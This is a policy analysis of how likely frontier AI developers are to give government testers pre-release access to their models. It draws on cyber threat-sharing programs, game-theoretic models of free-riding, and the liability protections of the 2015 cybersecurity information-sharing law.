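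Fees seem to matter much less for large companies than for small ones. CRISP charges a fee and has most of the large utilities, while the DIB program costs almost nothing and attracted about 8% of cleared contractors. This doesn't show that charging raises participation, because large utilities have security teams and budgets that a small supplier of machine parts lacks, and regulators can let a utility recover some of its costs from customers. Since July 2023, FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023) has offered utilities favorable treatment in the rates they charge if they join threat-sharing programs, but most of CRISP's growth came earlier, so the incentive can't explain it. Frontier developers are more like the large utilities, so fees are unlikely to deter them, though a delayed launch might.

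Clearances seem to have had little effect on whether companies joined. Membership in the DIB program grew by only about a third in the two years after the department dropped its clearance requirement, which suggests that the requirement wasn't the main thing keeping contractors out. Access to classified information doesn't seem to have been a great attraction either. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services offered classified protection but had few partners. CISA kept clearing people in private companies, and active clearances rose from 1,819 in 2023 to 1,991 in 2024, even though it shared no classified indicators in 2024. For AI developers, clearances are more a condition of taking part than a reward, because the test for a covered frontier model is classified.

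Organizations are probably more willing to share in small groups, though the evidence is indirect. CISA officials told DHS OIG that some federal agencies in AIS would share indicators only with other agencies, and that some organizations had rules against sharing outside their own industry. The agencies had already joined AIS, so their reluctance was about who would see the material. An AI developer has a similar concern, and it may care more about how many officials and contractors can access its model than about how many other developers take part.

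Distance from regulators is harder to judge. E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces mandatory security standards. To reassure utilities, E-ISAC keeps its staff and information separate from enforcement and removes a company's name before passing on what it reported. Some critics still think the connection discourages sharing. *NERC’s role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information*, a forum post on Energy Central, relays that conclusion from the policy group CSC 2.0, along with a reply that calls such concerns "overblown". CAISI is in a comparable position because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. E-ISAC's large membership suggests that companies will join despite such a connection, but it doesn't show how much information they withhold.

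All of these comparisons are subject to selection bias. The companies that joined CRISP were large and well staffed and had strong reasons to fear foreign hackers, so they might have joined even if its terms had been quite different. The first 14 companies in the vulnerability pilot were presumably among the keenest to join. Only the DIB program changed a major condition while its membership could be observed, and the pause in admissions makes even that result harder to interpret.

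Selection is a bigger problem for someone designing a scheme than for someone forecasting one. If frontier developers resemble the large utilities, a forecaster can expect high enrollment whether the utilities joined because of the terms or because of the kind of companies they were. But a designer who copied CRISP's terms could fail to attract reluctant companies, since the terms may not be why the utilities joined.

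### A rule for weighting the programs

To combine these records, start each program with a weight of 1 and ask three questions. Halve the weight for every "no".

1. Does the program have fewer than about 100 members, so that others would notice if one left?
2. Is each contribution irreplaceable, meaning that no other member could supply it?
3. Would a member lose the main benefit if it contributed nothing?

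For model access, the answer to all three questions is yes. Only a few companies are eligible, no one else can supply a developer's unreleased model, and testers can't report on a model they never receive. The halving is a judgment, not a figure derived from the data, but it makes the choice of comparisons explicit and lets others change it.

AIS and the DIB program each get three noes and a weight of 1/8. Both have had well over 100 members, different companies often see the same attack, and members receive warnings whether or not they send any. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services gets a higher weight, 1/4, because its membership is small. The vulnerability pilot keeps its full weight, as does CRISP if its current membership is still in the dozens. The answer to the second question is debatable for CRISP, because several utilities may see the same hackers, but only a utility itself can let analysts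 look for intruders on its network.

A program also needs a usable participation rate, and few have one. The vulnerability pilot has no count of eligible companies, and neither does Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. E-ISAC and Cyber Mutual Assistance cover many of the same utilities as CRISP, so including them would count one industry several times. That leaves CRISP, at about 90%, and the DIB program, at about 8%:

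- Equal weights: (90% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 49%
- Weights from the rule: (1 × 90% + 1/8 × 8%) ÷ (1 + 1/8) = 81%
- The same, with CRISP failing the second question: (1/2 × 90% + 1/8 × 8%) ÷ (1/2 + 1/8) = 74%

CRISP's 90% is a share of customers, whereas the DIB program's 8% is a share of companies. Counted by company, CRISP's rate in 2016 was also only a few percent, and with that rate no choice of weights would produce a high estimate. The share of customers is the better guide here because frontier developers are all the AI industry's equivalent of large utilities. At most a tenth of customers were outside CRISP, so few of the largest utilities can have stayed out.

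A reasonable starting estimate is therefore a 75% to 80% chance that a frontier developer signs an access agreement. This estimate covers only signing because, unlike a utility with a CRISP device on its network, a developer decides again before each launch whether to give access.

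## Estimating how far developers will free-ride

A developer that has signed an access agreement can still hold back its next model and benefit from its rivals' cooperation. Economists often blame this kind of free-riding when a sharing program has many members but few contributors.

A small hospital that joins a threat exchange and never sends anything may not be free-riding, because it may have nothing to send. A frontier developer with a launch coming up, however, always has a model that testers want, so if it sends nothing, it is withholding access to that model.

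### When a firm contributes

Contributing costs a firm staff time, some risk of a leak and perhaps a delay to its own plans. In return the firm may get something for itself, such as advice on fixing the weakness it reported. A program can also offer a contributor-only benefit, such as early warnings that nobody else receives. A firm that looks after its own interests contributes when:

private benefit + contributor-only benefit > cost

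The benefit to other firms doesn't appear in the formula, however large it is.

Suppose there are five firms. Contributing costs a firm 10, brings it a private benefit of 6, and is worth 4 to each of the other four.

- What the contributor gains: 6 − 10 = −4
- What the whole group receives: 6 + (4 × 4) = 22

Each firm withholds because contributing would leave it 4 worse off, even though its contribution would give the group 22 at a cost of 10. If all five contributed, each would gain 12 (6 + 16 − 10). But a firm that withheld while the other four contributed would gain 16, so each has a reason to withhold.

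With a contributor-only benefit of 5, contributing brings a firm 6 + 5 = 11, which is more than the cost of 10, so each firm contributes regardless of what the others do. The margin is only 1, and a slightly longer delay or slightly greater fear of leaks would eliminate it.

A program can also make other firms' data the benefit that only contributors receive. A firm then gains 4 from each other contributor by contributing itself. If two others contribute, its benefit from contributing is 6 + 8 = 14, which makes joining them clearly worthwhile. If no others do, the benefit is only 6, so no firm wants to go first. This rule can keep a program going but can't start one. AIS had no such rule, and only 3.6% of its participants contributed in 2018.

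### What changes when the firms are rivals

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that firms may withhold information even when sharing it costs them nothing. It models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and what portion of the results to pass on. In the simplest case, help from the other firm replaces a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 alone, and a firm that shares passes on half.

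| | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only B shares | 5 | 10 |

Both firms end up equally secure in every row, so sharing saves each of them a third of its spending. But A saves even more by withholding, because B then has to spend 10 without A's help, and A receives half of that instead of half of 6.67. The same is true for B, so neither shares when each firm chooses for itself.

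Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing center. That fits their prediction, although some of those companies may not have belonged to a center.

Their remedy is to charge each member for other members' losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under ideal sharing. A firm that withheld useful information would then pay for the resulting losses. To set the subsidy, though, the sharing body would have to know each member's chance of a breach at every level of spending, and it is hard to imagine companies revealing that to a body they don't trust with ordinary incident reports.

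This analysis leaves out competition for customers. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, include it and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks having its secrets leak and scare off its customers. But sharing also makes its rival's product more trustworthy, so the rival can charge more, which reduces the pressure on the firm to cut its own prices. If this effect is strong enough, both firms share, and each shares more when the other does.

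In their analysis, firms share more when they are larger and when customers can switch between them more easily. They also share more when they join one after the other, because the first to join knows that a generous commitment will lead the second to share more. Even so, the firms share less than they would if they acted together to maximize the industry's profits, and less still than would be best for society.

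Frontier developers are large, and many customers can switch between their models fairly easily, so those conditions look favorable. The assumption that one firm's sharing raises demand for its rival's product is more doubtful, and Gal-Or and Ghose found that without this effect neither firm shares at all. A customer who hears that the government tested one company's model probably won't think better of a rival's untested one. The customer may well think better of the tested model, but that private benefit would encourage access only if customers care about government testing. Free-riding also returns in their analysis when shared information lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, because the rival can then cut its prices.

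### What changes when the decision comes up again

Developers launch new models several times a year, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) studied this kind of repeated decision in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*. In a single round, the firms in their model face the same problem as the five firms above, and none of them shares. Over many rounds, each firm can base its sharing on what the others did in earlier rounds.

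The five-firm example shows how this works, even without a contributor-only benefit. Suppose the firms agree that if anyone withholds, all of them will stop contributing for good. A firm that withholds gets 16 once and nothing afterwards. A firm that keeps contributing gets 12 every round. If δ is the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one, contributing is better when:

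12 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 16, which means δ ≥ 0.25

A firm therefore has to care about the next round at least a quarter as much as it cares about this one, which seems a modest requirement. But the calculation assumes that everyone notices when a firm withholds information, and Naghizadeh and Liu point out that nobody can be sure a company has disclosed everything. They prove that firms can still sustain nearly full sharing if they are patient enough and a monitor catches concealment more than half the time and wrongly suspects an honest firm less than half the time. The monitor can be a single body that publishes its assessments, or the firms can watch one another and compare their suspicions.

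How patient they must be depends on the chance of getting caught. If nobody ever accuses an honest firm, the five-firm example gives these figures:

| Chance that others notice | Lowest δ at which firms contribute |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.77 |

False accusations make free-riding even harder to deter. If each of five honest firms has a 5% chance of coming under suspicion in a round, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will. A permanent punishment would soon end the sharing, so the firms need a temporary one, which deters less.

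*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the wider field, counts only 12 analyses of this kind on threat sharing, from early work on two firms to later work on networks of many firms. Laube and Böhme (2017) surveyed the research in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and concluded that defenders often exchange less than is socially desirable. They also warned that many theorists assume sharing is beneficial, and that empirical checks are often missing. The theory can therefore help forecasters decide what to look for, but they need data to estimate the sizes of the effects.

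### Who contributes in practice

The most detailed count comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which volunteers founded in March 2020 to collect information about cyberattacks that exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join, and non-members could use its list of malicious websites for free. More than 4,000 people and organizations joined within three months. By May, users at more than 60,000 internet addresses had accessed the list.

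Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, joined the coalition openly as researchers and collected every submission to its main sharing group.

- By July 2020 the group had accepted 738 users, of whom 47 submitted anything: 47 ÷ 738 = 6.4%
- Ten of those 47 made 90% of the submissions

The concentration isn't peculiar to the pandemic. At PhishTank, where volunteers report fraudulent websites, the ten most active users made about 70% of submissions.

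Some of the other 691 users must have joined to protect their own organization and had no discoveries to offer, so it would be wrong to call them all free-riders. Users who did submit something often saw no result, because the coalition accepted a website automatically only if at least ten existing security scanners had already flagged it. Only about 5% of the sites that users submitted reached the final list. Bouwman and colleagues didn't measure whether this discouraged anyone, but the rule gave users much less reason to contribute something new.

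Most of the list came from commercial security companies, including Microsoft and Symantec, which gave non-customers data they could have sold. Several asked the coalition not to name them, so publicity can't have been the motive for all of them. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that the emergency temporarily suspended the normal economics of data sharing. Members' activity peaked after about ten days and had nearly died out by July. A serious AI incident could similarly make developers more generous for a while, so the access they give in the following weeks may be a poor guide to what they will give over several years.

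Counts like these show who contributed but not why. To study the reasons, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, surveyed 262 members of a Swiss exchange for operators of critical infrastructure. They measured how often and how intensively people shared, and tested whether sharing was associated with their attitudes and expectations. They predicted that people would share more if they expected a reward, useful information in return or a better reputation, and less if sharing took a lot of effort. They also expected trust to partly replace reciprocity, because someone who is confident of receiving useful information doesn't need a favor returned each time.

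The survey found significant associations between behavior of this kind and sharing, but it can't establish which came first, since people who share a lot may come to trust the exchange as a result. It also covers individuals who were already members. At an AI company, a security engineer who gets on well with government testers may be eager to help, but executives and lawyers decide whether the testers get access to an unreleased model. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, an analysis of 262 answers from a center of the same kind, includes institutional barriers among its possible predictors, and for developers those may matter more than personal trust.

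### What a developer can get for free

A bank that withholds its own indicators can still use everyone else's, but a developer can't use a rival's test in the same way. If officials discover that a competitor's model helps users attack power stations, the developer learns little about its own model, which has different training and safeguards. This removes the most familiar form of free-riding, along with the mechanism Gordon and colleagues described, in which a firm relies on its partner's security spending.

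Other benefits don't require participation. If four of five leading developers let officials test their models, the public may feel safer about AI in general, and Congress may see less need to make testing compulsory. The fifth developer would share both benefits. It may also win customers by releasing its model during a competitor's 30-day review, before they can compare the two. The cyber programs had no real equivalent to this, because a bank could send CISA an indicator without interrupting its own business.

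Outright refusal is still a poor way to collect these benefits when there are so few developers. One of five developers can't assume, as a firm among thousands can, that its absence won't change government policy. Suppose a refusal would raise the chance of a compulsory law by ten percentage points, and the law would leave the developer worse off by 50. Taking part would then be worth 0.10 × 50 = 5 to that developer, the same as a contributor-only benefit of 5.

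In the original example, a benefit of 5 was enough to make every firm contribute, but firms had no low-effort way to do so. Suppose a developer can also give shallow access, such as a few days with a heavily filtered model. Officials and journalists see only that it took part, so the developer still gets the full benefit of 5. It avoids most of the burden of full access, but learns less about its model.

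| | Benefit of being seen to take part | Useful findings | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give shallow access | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Give full access | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

Developers do better by giving full access than by refusing, but they do best by giving shallow access. Free-riding should therefore appear mostly as access that comes late or reveals little, while the list of participants stays complete. Executive Order 14409 allows this because it sets no minimum period of access.

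In this example, if shallow access earned only 1 in recognition instead of 5, its net gain would fall to 0 and full access would become the best choice. Making participation more attractive in general would not have this effect. If the benefit of being seen to take part rose from 5 to 10 for both shallow and full access, shallow access would still win by 3. A government that wants deep access therefore has to reward it specifically, for example by giving fuller findings or faster reviews to developers that provide a near-final model with its safeguards off.

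Shallow access can have causes other than free-riding, such as fear of leaks or a rushed launch. A forecaster can partly distinguish them by watching what leads a developer to give deeper access. If the developer fears leaks, better security at the testing site should lead it to give more, whatever its rivals do. If it is free-riding, better security will make little difference, and it may give even less once its rivals' cooperation has reassured the public.

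### Can five developers police one another?

One reasonable objection is that free-riding is mainly a problem of large groups, where nobody notices who isn't taking part. The leading AI companies watch one another closely, hire one another's staff, meet the same officials and face the same decision at every launch. Under those conditions, cooperation emerged in the repeated example with a δ of only 0.25.

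The objection is strong for signing and outright refusal. NIST and the companies announce access agreements, and a developer that had stayed out would have to explain itself to reporters. But much of the testing is confidential and some is classified, so a rival can't easily tell how many days testers had, which safeguards the developer removed or how much technical information it supplied. If rivals have a 10% chance of noticing shallow access, δ has to be at least 0.77, and a company that believes the next launch could decide the race may give the one after it less weight than that.

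Developers would also struggle to punish a rival they had caught free-riding. In the five-firm example, the others punish a free-rider by withholding their own contributions. If Anthropic gave testers less access because Google had done so, the testers would have less access to both companies' models, and Anthropic would have to explain the change to the same officials. Anthropic could complain in public instead, which would take little effort, but a company that gives only shallow access itself has good reason to keep quiet.

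The government is much better placed to act as the monitor that Naghizadeh and Liu had in mind, since its staff know exactly what they received. After each release, it could publish how long testers had the model, whether the safeguards were on and how close the model was to the final version. None of this would reveal the test results. But the White House hasn't even published its August 2026 framework, so for now mutual policing probably does a lot to get developers to enroll but little to make them give deeper access.

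### When each developer waits for the others

So far we have assumed that a developer loses the same amount by taking part whatever its rivals do. But a delay hurts a developer much more if its rivals all release immediately than if they all wait too. Some developers may therefore be willing to give full access only if enough of their rivals do.

This example again has five identical developers. Each gets a private benefit of 6 and a contributor-only benefit of 5, or 11 in total. The cost is still 10 if two rivals take part, but it now falls by 3 for each additional rival and rises by 3 for each one fewer.

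| Rivals taking part | Cost of joining | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −5 |
| 1 | 13 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | +4 |
| 4 | 4 | +7 |

The tipping point is two developers. If nobody takes part, no developer wants to start, because it would lose 5. If two commit, a third gains 1 by joining, a fourth then gains 4 and a fifth gains 7. The first two lose 2 each at first, but each gains 7 once all five have joined. The same five companies, with the same preferences, could therefore end up with no participation or full participation, depending on whether two of them commit first.

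The example also shows how participation could collapse. If all five developers take part, one or two can leave and the others will still want to stay. If a third leaves, the remaining two each have only one partner and are better off leaving too. A forecaster who sees participation fall from five to three therefore shouldn't expect the decline to stay gradual.

Real developers aren't identical. If customers would mostly switch to the company with the best model, the other developers will care more about whether that company is waiting than about how many rivals are. If they give its decision as much weight as those of two ordinary rivals, its participation alone can bring in everyone else. Gal-Or and Ghose's result on firms that join in sequence is consistent with this, since the first firm to join commits more when it expects others to follow.

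A scheme designer can make it easier for the first developers to join by raising the contributor-only benefit from 5 to 8, which would lower the tipping point from two developers to one. Without raising the benefit, the designer could instead use an agreement that takes effect only when three developers have signed, so that none of them has to take part alone while waiting for the others. Each of the three would gain 1 from the start. Such an agreement can also secure depth of access, as long as it sets a minimum length of access and the government confirms that each developer has provided it.

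The number of developers with CAISI agreements grew from two in August 2024 to five in May 2026. This is weak evidence of tipping, because 21 months is a long time in this industry and political pressure could explain the later signatures just as well. It does suggest that the leading developers no longer wait for one another to sign. They may still wait for one another before giving full access, since none of them can see whether the others are giving it.

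A reasonable starting estimate is that a developer that has signed has a 90% chance of supplying at least one major model before release in a given year, because supplying none would be conspicuous and a token contribution takes little effort. Deep access is much less likely. The nearest cyber evidence is the AIS feedback, in which 6 of 17 participants (35%) did not report missing context. The chance that a model supplied before release comes with deep access is probably a little higher, at 40% to 50%, because CAISI's testers can ask a developer for more during an evaluation, which AIS recipients could not do.

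## Checking liability and confidentiality protections

After a government test, officials hold material the developer wanted to keep secret, and there may be a written record of how dangerous its model is. When deciding how much access to give, the developer will want to know who else could obtain that record and what they could do with it.

Banks and utilities had similar worries about sharing threat information, and Congress responded in the 2015 Act with five main legal protections. No federal statute gives AI developers equivalent protections for giving the government access to a model. If the protections greatly increased sharing in cybersecurity, a forecaster should expect developers to give less access without them. But hardly anyone has measured their effect on sharing.

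### What the 2015 Act protects

Suppose a bank finds malicious software on one of its machines and sends the indicators to CISA. A customer could sue, claiming that the bank passed on a private email, or a small business could sue, claiming that it lost sales because the bank wrongly listed its website as malicious. *Protection from liability* (2024), in the U.S. Code, requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies for sharing or receiving indicators, which also saves the companies most of the cost of a defense. The immunity also covers the network monitoring that turns up the indicators.

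To qualify, the bank must share for a cybersecurity purpose, secure the indicators against unauthorized access, and remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. These conditions come from the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The bank only has to remove information it knows is personal when it shares, so it shouldn't lose the immunity over an honest oversight.

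If the bank shares with the federal government, it generally also has to go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, by email, web form or automated connection. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, describes information sent this way as better protected than information shared in other ways. A bank that emailed an indicator to the FBI instead would probably lose the immunity but keep most of its other protections. The President may open a second channel at another agency, but not at the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. That exclusion would be awkward for AI developers because the NSA's director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

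Antitrust law was another concern, because security teams at rival banks can appear to be colluding when they share information. The Act allows private companies to exchange indicators and help one another without breaking antitrust law, as long as the purpose is to prevent, investigate or limit a cyber threat. It still prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging plans for future competition.

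Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a breach so that opponents in a lawsuit can't demand the results. This protection is called privilege, and a company usually loses it by voluntarily giving a privileged document to an outsider. A trade secret can lose its legal status in much the same way. The 2015 Act prevents both losses when a company gives an indicator to the federal government, according to the U.S. Code. The company can also designate what it sends as its own proprietary information.

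The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release many of their records to anyone who asks. A journalist or a criminal could use a request to find out which banks had suffered attacks. The 2015 Act exempts shared indicators from FOIA and from state records laws, and requires officials to withhold them "without discretion". Without those two words, an official might decide to release an indicator in the public interest.

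The bank may worry most about its regulator, which could treat the indicator as proof of poor security and impose a fine. The Act's regulatory-use limit bars federal, state and local governments from using a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Officials may still use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules, investigate certain crimes, such as fraud, espionage and trade-secret theft, and respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm. The limit applies only to the indicator, so a regulator that hears about the breach from a customer can investigate as usual.

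The Act gives a company that shares an indicator no right to similar information in return. It also creates no duty to warn others or to act on a warning, though other laws could still impose one. This should reassure a company that fears receiving more indicators than its staff can handle.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that much of the 2015 Senate debate on the Act concerned privacy. It adds that recent reviews by inspectors general have not found companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of the Act.

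### Did protection increase sharing?

CNAS argues that the Act has "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defenses and that its protections gave companies the confidence to share. The AIS record offers little support for this. The immunity for sharing with the government took effect by mid-February 2016, shortly before AIS started, but after two years AIS had only a handful of contributors. Enrollment later fell sharply while the same protections remained in force.

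Legal protection was not sufficient to make companies contribute. Poor implementation doesn't seem to explain this, since GAO reported in 2023 that all seven agencies responsible for the Act had developed the policies and procedures it required.

It is harder to tell whether protection helped at all, because the Act covered every American company at the same time and left no unprotected group for comparison. Without the Act, AIS might have had even fewer contributors.

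The other cyber programs suggest that at least some companies will share without such a statute. Many of the large utilities in CRISP by 2016 must have decided to join before the Act existed or very soon afterwards. The Defense Department's program for contractors is more than three years older than the Act. Members of both programs had agreements about how others could use their information, which may have reassured them enough.

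Some companies also continued to worry about regulators and antitrust law, even though the Act limits regulators and grants an antitrust exemption. Perhaps their lawyers didn't trust these provisions, or the security staff who decided whether to share had never heard of them. In either case, the provisions encouraged less sharing than their wording would suggest.

### What happened when the protections lapsed

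Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and then missed the deadline to renew it. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing CISA's guidance, reports that the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the Act did not protect what they shared then. Information they had shared earlier remained protected under the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019).

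The lapses could have shown whether the protections are necessary. If companies share information because of the protections, sharing should fall when the protections lapse and recover when they return.

Many people predicted that sharing would fall. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies "may be less willing" to share, and that the market in which companies provide cybersecurity services to one another might collapse. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) warned clients of additional legal uncertainty. According to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026), 35 business groups wrote to congressional negotiators in November 2026 that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's "legal certainty". The groups were lobbying for a ten-year renewal, so their letter is weak evidence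 of what their members would do without one.

Observers reported smaller effects. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2025), sharing continued through the first lapse, though companies had to reassess the risks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members had joined the alliance to share, so they were probably among the last companies that would stop.

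The only precise figure, however, is a drop of about 70% in indicators shared across sectors during the lapse. It comes from SecurityScorecard's *Critical Update* (2026), a security company's summary of its own webinar. The summary gives no data or method for the figure and ends by offering readers a free demonstration of the company's product. A drop that large would be hard to reconcile with what Daniel saw, unless it occurred mostly among companies outside groups like his.

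Nobody seems to have published a proper measurement. The inspector general's yearly AIS totals wouldn't settle the matter either, because the first lapse was so short:

- Share of 2025 without protection: 43 days ÷ 365 = 11.8%
- Effect of a 70% fall on the yearly total: 0.70 × 11.8% = 8.2%

AIS volume varies so much from year to year that an 8% dip would not stand out. CISA could run a better test by using its own records to count how many non-federal participants sent at least one indicator each week before, during and after the first lapse. The second lapse was too short for this test, since it ran from a Saturday to the following Tuesday.

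Even weekly counts would be hard to interpret. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, which could have reduced sharing for reasons unrelated to the protections. Senator Gary Peters had also introduced a bill to make the protections retroactive, so companies may have kept sharing in the hope that Congress would cover them later. Even if sharing stayed fairly normal for those six weeks, we could therefore infer little about what companies would do if they expected the protections never to return.

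The protections are in force again for now. The second renewal ran through September 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then extended them to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). According to Starks, the House version of the annual defense bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long-term renewal unless it also restricts how officials deal with social media companies. As of early December, a company considering joining a sharing program could count on the protections for only a few more days.

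Private agreements can partly substitute for the Act's protections. After the second lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) advised companies to review their agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* reports that some industry sharing centers already offer members their own protections and planned to continue whatever happened to the Act. One expert it interviewed expected companies to otherwise need "complicated legal agreements". Five AI developers with large legal departments can afford to negotiate those, unlike thousands of small firms, which is one reason to expect the developers to depend less on a statute than the average AIS participant did.

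### What AI developers have instead

The 2015 Act protects companies that share indicators and "defensive measures", which are tools or techniques for blocking an attack. An unreleased AI model is neither, although a software flaw that the model discovered could count as an indicator. Even then, the developer might not get every protection, because the Act's immunity generally depends on sharing through DHS, and Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for such flaws. Latham & Watkins noted that the order leaves open whether the public could request information submitted to the clearinghouse, or whether regulators could use it in enforcement.

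Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the Act's definitions cover much of what companies need to share about AI. But he wanted Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers.

For the model itself, a developer has to rely on the order, its agreement with CAISI and general law:

| Risk | Indicator under the 2015 Act | Model under Executive Order 14409 | Model under a CAISI agreement | General law |
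|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sues over the sharing | Courts dismiss the suit if the company met the conditions | No protection | No known protection | Ordinary defenses only |
| Antitrust claims | Exempt, for security purposes | No exemption | No known exemption | Agreements between rivals carry some risk |
| Loss of trade secrets or privilege | Sharing waives neither | "Appropriate" terms on intellectual property and nondisclosure | Terms not public | A nondisclosure agreement usually preserves trade secrets, but often not privilege |
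| Public-records requests | Officials must withhold | No new exemption | Terms not public | FOIA exempts trade secrets and properly classified records |
| Use by regulators | Off limits for lawful activities, with exceptions | "Appropriate" terms on use | Terms not public | No general limit |
| Use in a victim's lawsuit | The company's own copy remains within reach | No protection | No known protection | Courts can usually order the developer to produce it |

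The unpublished White House framework may turn the order's "appropriate" terms into firmer promises. The President can tell agencies how to handle a model and promise that they won't use test results against its developer, but only a legislature can stop other people from suing. The next president can also withdraw such promises. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI less than 15 months after it was signed in October 2023.

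Less is known about the terms of CAISI's agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that those with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Findings are therefore less likely to become public, but the agreements can't bind a court or an injured person who never signed them.

Trade-secret law gives developers substantial protection against deliberate leaks. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that companies can't sue for damages under that law, and prosecuting the employee wouldn't get a stolen model back. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

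Public-records law protects what a developer supplies better than it protects what officials write. One FOIA exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information "obtained from a person", which should include a model's design and training methods. A government report on the model fits that wording less clearly, although officials can usually withhold the parts that would reveal what the developer gave them. Classified findings have a separate exemption, so CAISI's unclassified reports are probably more exposed to disclosure than the NSA's.

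Existing law could narrow this gap. When an agency and a company work under a formal cooperative research agreement, the agency can keep some results confidential for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. The texts of CAISI's agreements don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether developers have this protection.

The missing regulatory-use limit may worry developers more, because CAISI's parent department also controls exports. The administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance, though it doesn't link this one to a voluntary test. A developer could still reasonably wonder whether an alarming test result would lead to a similar order.

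Without an antitrust exemption, competing developers who try to solve the waiting problem by agreeing among themselves to delay their products risk an antitrust investigation. They can avoid most of that risk if each makes its own agreement with the government and the government sets the same minimum review for everyone.

Privilege affects depth of access most directly. Testers learn more if the developer shares its internal assessments of what could go wrong, some of which its lawyers will have requested. Those lawyers may advise against sharing them, because doing so voluntarily could waive privilege and let anyone who later sues the company see them. The developer can still supply the model but withhold the documents. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial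 tests.

### When a test result becomes evidence

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks if a user phrases the request in a certain way. They tell the developer 20 days into a 30-day review. The developer adds a filter, decides it works well enough and releases the model on schedule. Three months later, a criminal gets around the filter and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer for negligence.

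To win, the family has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the death. The developer could have argued that nobody had foreseen such an attack, but because of the test, the family's lawyer can ask why the company released the model ten days after the government had described the danger. The finding could also help the family obtain punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness.

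The family could get the finding without the government's help, because courts routinely order companies to hand over relevant documents before a trial. In federal civil cases, the rules of evidence also generally allow factual findings from authorized government investigations. If the finding is classified, the government might keep it out of court. That would help this developer, but it could hurt a developer that wanted to tell the jury its model had passed a classified test.

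Extending the 2015 Act to AI models would hardly change the outcome. The Act gives immunity from suits over sharing information, but the family is suing over the release. Its limit on regulatory use restricts governments, not victims. Restrictions on disclosure might make it hard for the family to get the government's copy of the finding, but the developer also has a copy.

How much this exposure should discourage a developer depends on whether it can fix what the testers find. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that leads to a $500 million lawsuit. The family has a 20% chance of winning if nobody tested the model and a 60% chance if the developer received a warning. A proper fix would cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%.

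| | Chance of disaster | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government test | 2% | 20% | $2.0 million |
| Test, no effective fix | 2% | 60% | $6.0 million |
| Test and effective fix | 0.5% | 60% | $1.5 million |

In this example, testing triples the developer's expected legal cost if the developer can't fix the problem, and lowers that cost only if the fix removes more than two-thirds of the risk. Timing therefore matters, because testing a nearly finished model leaves little time for repairs. Testing a less finished model earlier, then briefly checking the final version, would reduce the legal risk without giving anyone immunity.

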